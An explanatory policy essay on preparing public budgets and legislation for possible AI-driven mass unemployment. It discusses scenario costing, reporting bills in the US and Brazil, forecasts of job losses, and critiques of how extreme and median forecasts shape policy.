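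A law that paid $100 billion in extra benefits in any year when unemployment exceeded 8 percent would cost nothing and do nothing under the baseline, which keeps unemployment close to 4 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance of such a year, the law's expected cost is $5 billion a year, and if AI raises the chance to 10 percent, the expected cost doubles. *Estimating the Cost of One-Sided Bets* (2020) explains that for laws with triggers, the CBO simulates many possible paths of the economy and averages the costs. That is the right method, but simulations based on past economic fluctuations will understate both the cost and the benefit of a law meant for something that has never happened.

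A modest improvement would be to publish a severe scenario alongside the baseline, as the Federal Reserve does in its bank stress tests. Legislators could then see what each tax and benefit would do under both scenarios.

### The July letter and the bills

*Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that more than 200 economists and executives published an open letter on AI's economic effects on 13 July 2026. They warned of possible "large-scale job displacement" and told governments, companies and the public to be ready. The letter is weak evidence about the odds of mass job loss because it warns only of what could happen. It is better evidence that people who give different odds can agree on preparing, as the loss table for doing little, standby measures and redesign would suggest.

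Lawmakers have so far found it easier to propose counting job losses than helping the people affected. In November 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired and retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of it. The last figure would be the most useful, because young workers' trouble shows up in hiring and no official statistic measures it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again. They may find more interest then, since Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid AI build-out partly decided the November midterm elections.

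The weak point is that companies would judge the cause themselves. A firm that cut staff because sales were poor may prefer to credit AI, which sounds better to investors, and a firm worried about its reputation may hide AI's role. New York State has asked employers since March 2025 to tick a box on layoff notices if automation was a reason, and in the first months no employer did. Even an honest employer often couldn't say whether it would have filled a post without AI. The figures would still be worth having if researchers compared firms' answers with their payroll records, because they would cost little to collect and a government that chooses to wait and watch needs data.

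In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill with a chapter on workers and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would require regulators to work with the labour ministry on guidelines to reduce the risk of displacement, encourage continuous training and strengthen collective bargaining. It has no new benefit or trigger. Like the American bill, it suits a mild planning case, although its supporters can fairly say that guidelines and better data would be useful in a severe one too.

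Some politicians do plan for the extreme case. In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, under Bernie Sanders, estimated in a report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, about 60 percent of all employment. Sanders proposed a 32-hour week, a tax on robots and a share of company stock for workers. The staff used ChatGPT to judge how far machines could do the tasks in each occupation, so the estimate measures exposure to automation. There may be good arguments for a shorter week that don't depend on this estimate.

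### Two complaints about planning cases

Critics of the extreme case say that it suits the companies selling AI. A warning that a product could replace half of all junior office workers is also a claim about how good the product is, and investors may hear it that way. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Official bodies face similar suspicion. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page lists three leaders of its AI task force, none of whom represents workers: Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive.

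A forecaster's financial interest is a fair reason to check the numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Financial interest can also favor either forecast. Andreessen expects AI to create more work than it removes, which is at least as convenient for someone selling AI as a warning of mass job loss. Huang has a financial interest too, because he sells the chips. It helps to look at what forecasters ask for. A company's warning of mass unemployment deserves more suspicion when the company then requests faster permits than when it proposes a tax on itself.

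Critics also say that talk of mass unemployment draws attention away from current problems. Young workers are struggling to start careers in exposed occupations, average pay is growing more slowly than prices, and the Economic Policy Institute thinks workers' lost bargaining power matters more than AI does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such effect in a related debate. In their survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, reading about AI as a threat to humanity's existence made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms. But the experiments measured public concern, not how legislators use their limited time. Legislators who spend time on a hypothetical basic income have less time for a benefit system that already excludes new graduates.

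The opposite complaint is that median forecasts make people complacent. A minister who reads that economists expect 5 percent unemployment will probably conclude that nothing needs doing, even though those economists' own uncertainty allows for a several percent chance that it exceeds 10 percent. The economists on a panel can also share a mistake. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* concludes that settling the debate over AI's capabilities would barely help the officials who set interest rates, because the survey's economists disagree much more about AI's effects than about its progress. But an official who therefore stopped following AI progress would be relying on the economists' view that very capable AI would change little by 2030, which is the most contested assumption in the debate.

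Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* recommends that the Federal Reserve say plainly that nobody can forecast AI's effect on productivity and jobs. That is more honest than a confident median forecast, but it may not prevent complacency. Officials without a forecast still have to write a budget, and they will usually write it from the baseline, which amounts to forecasting that AI changes very little. Admitting ignorance would do more good if it came with a second set of figures showing the same budget at 10 percent unemployment.
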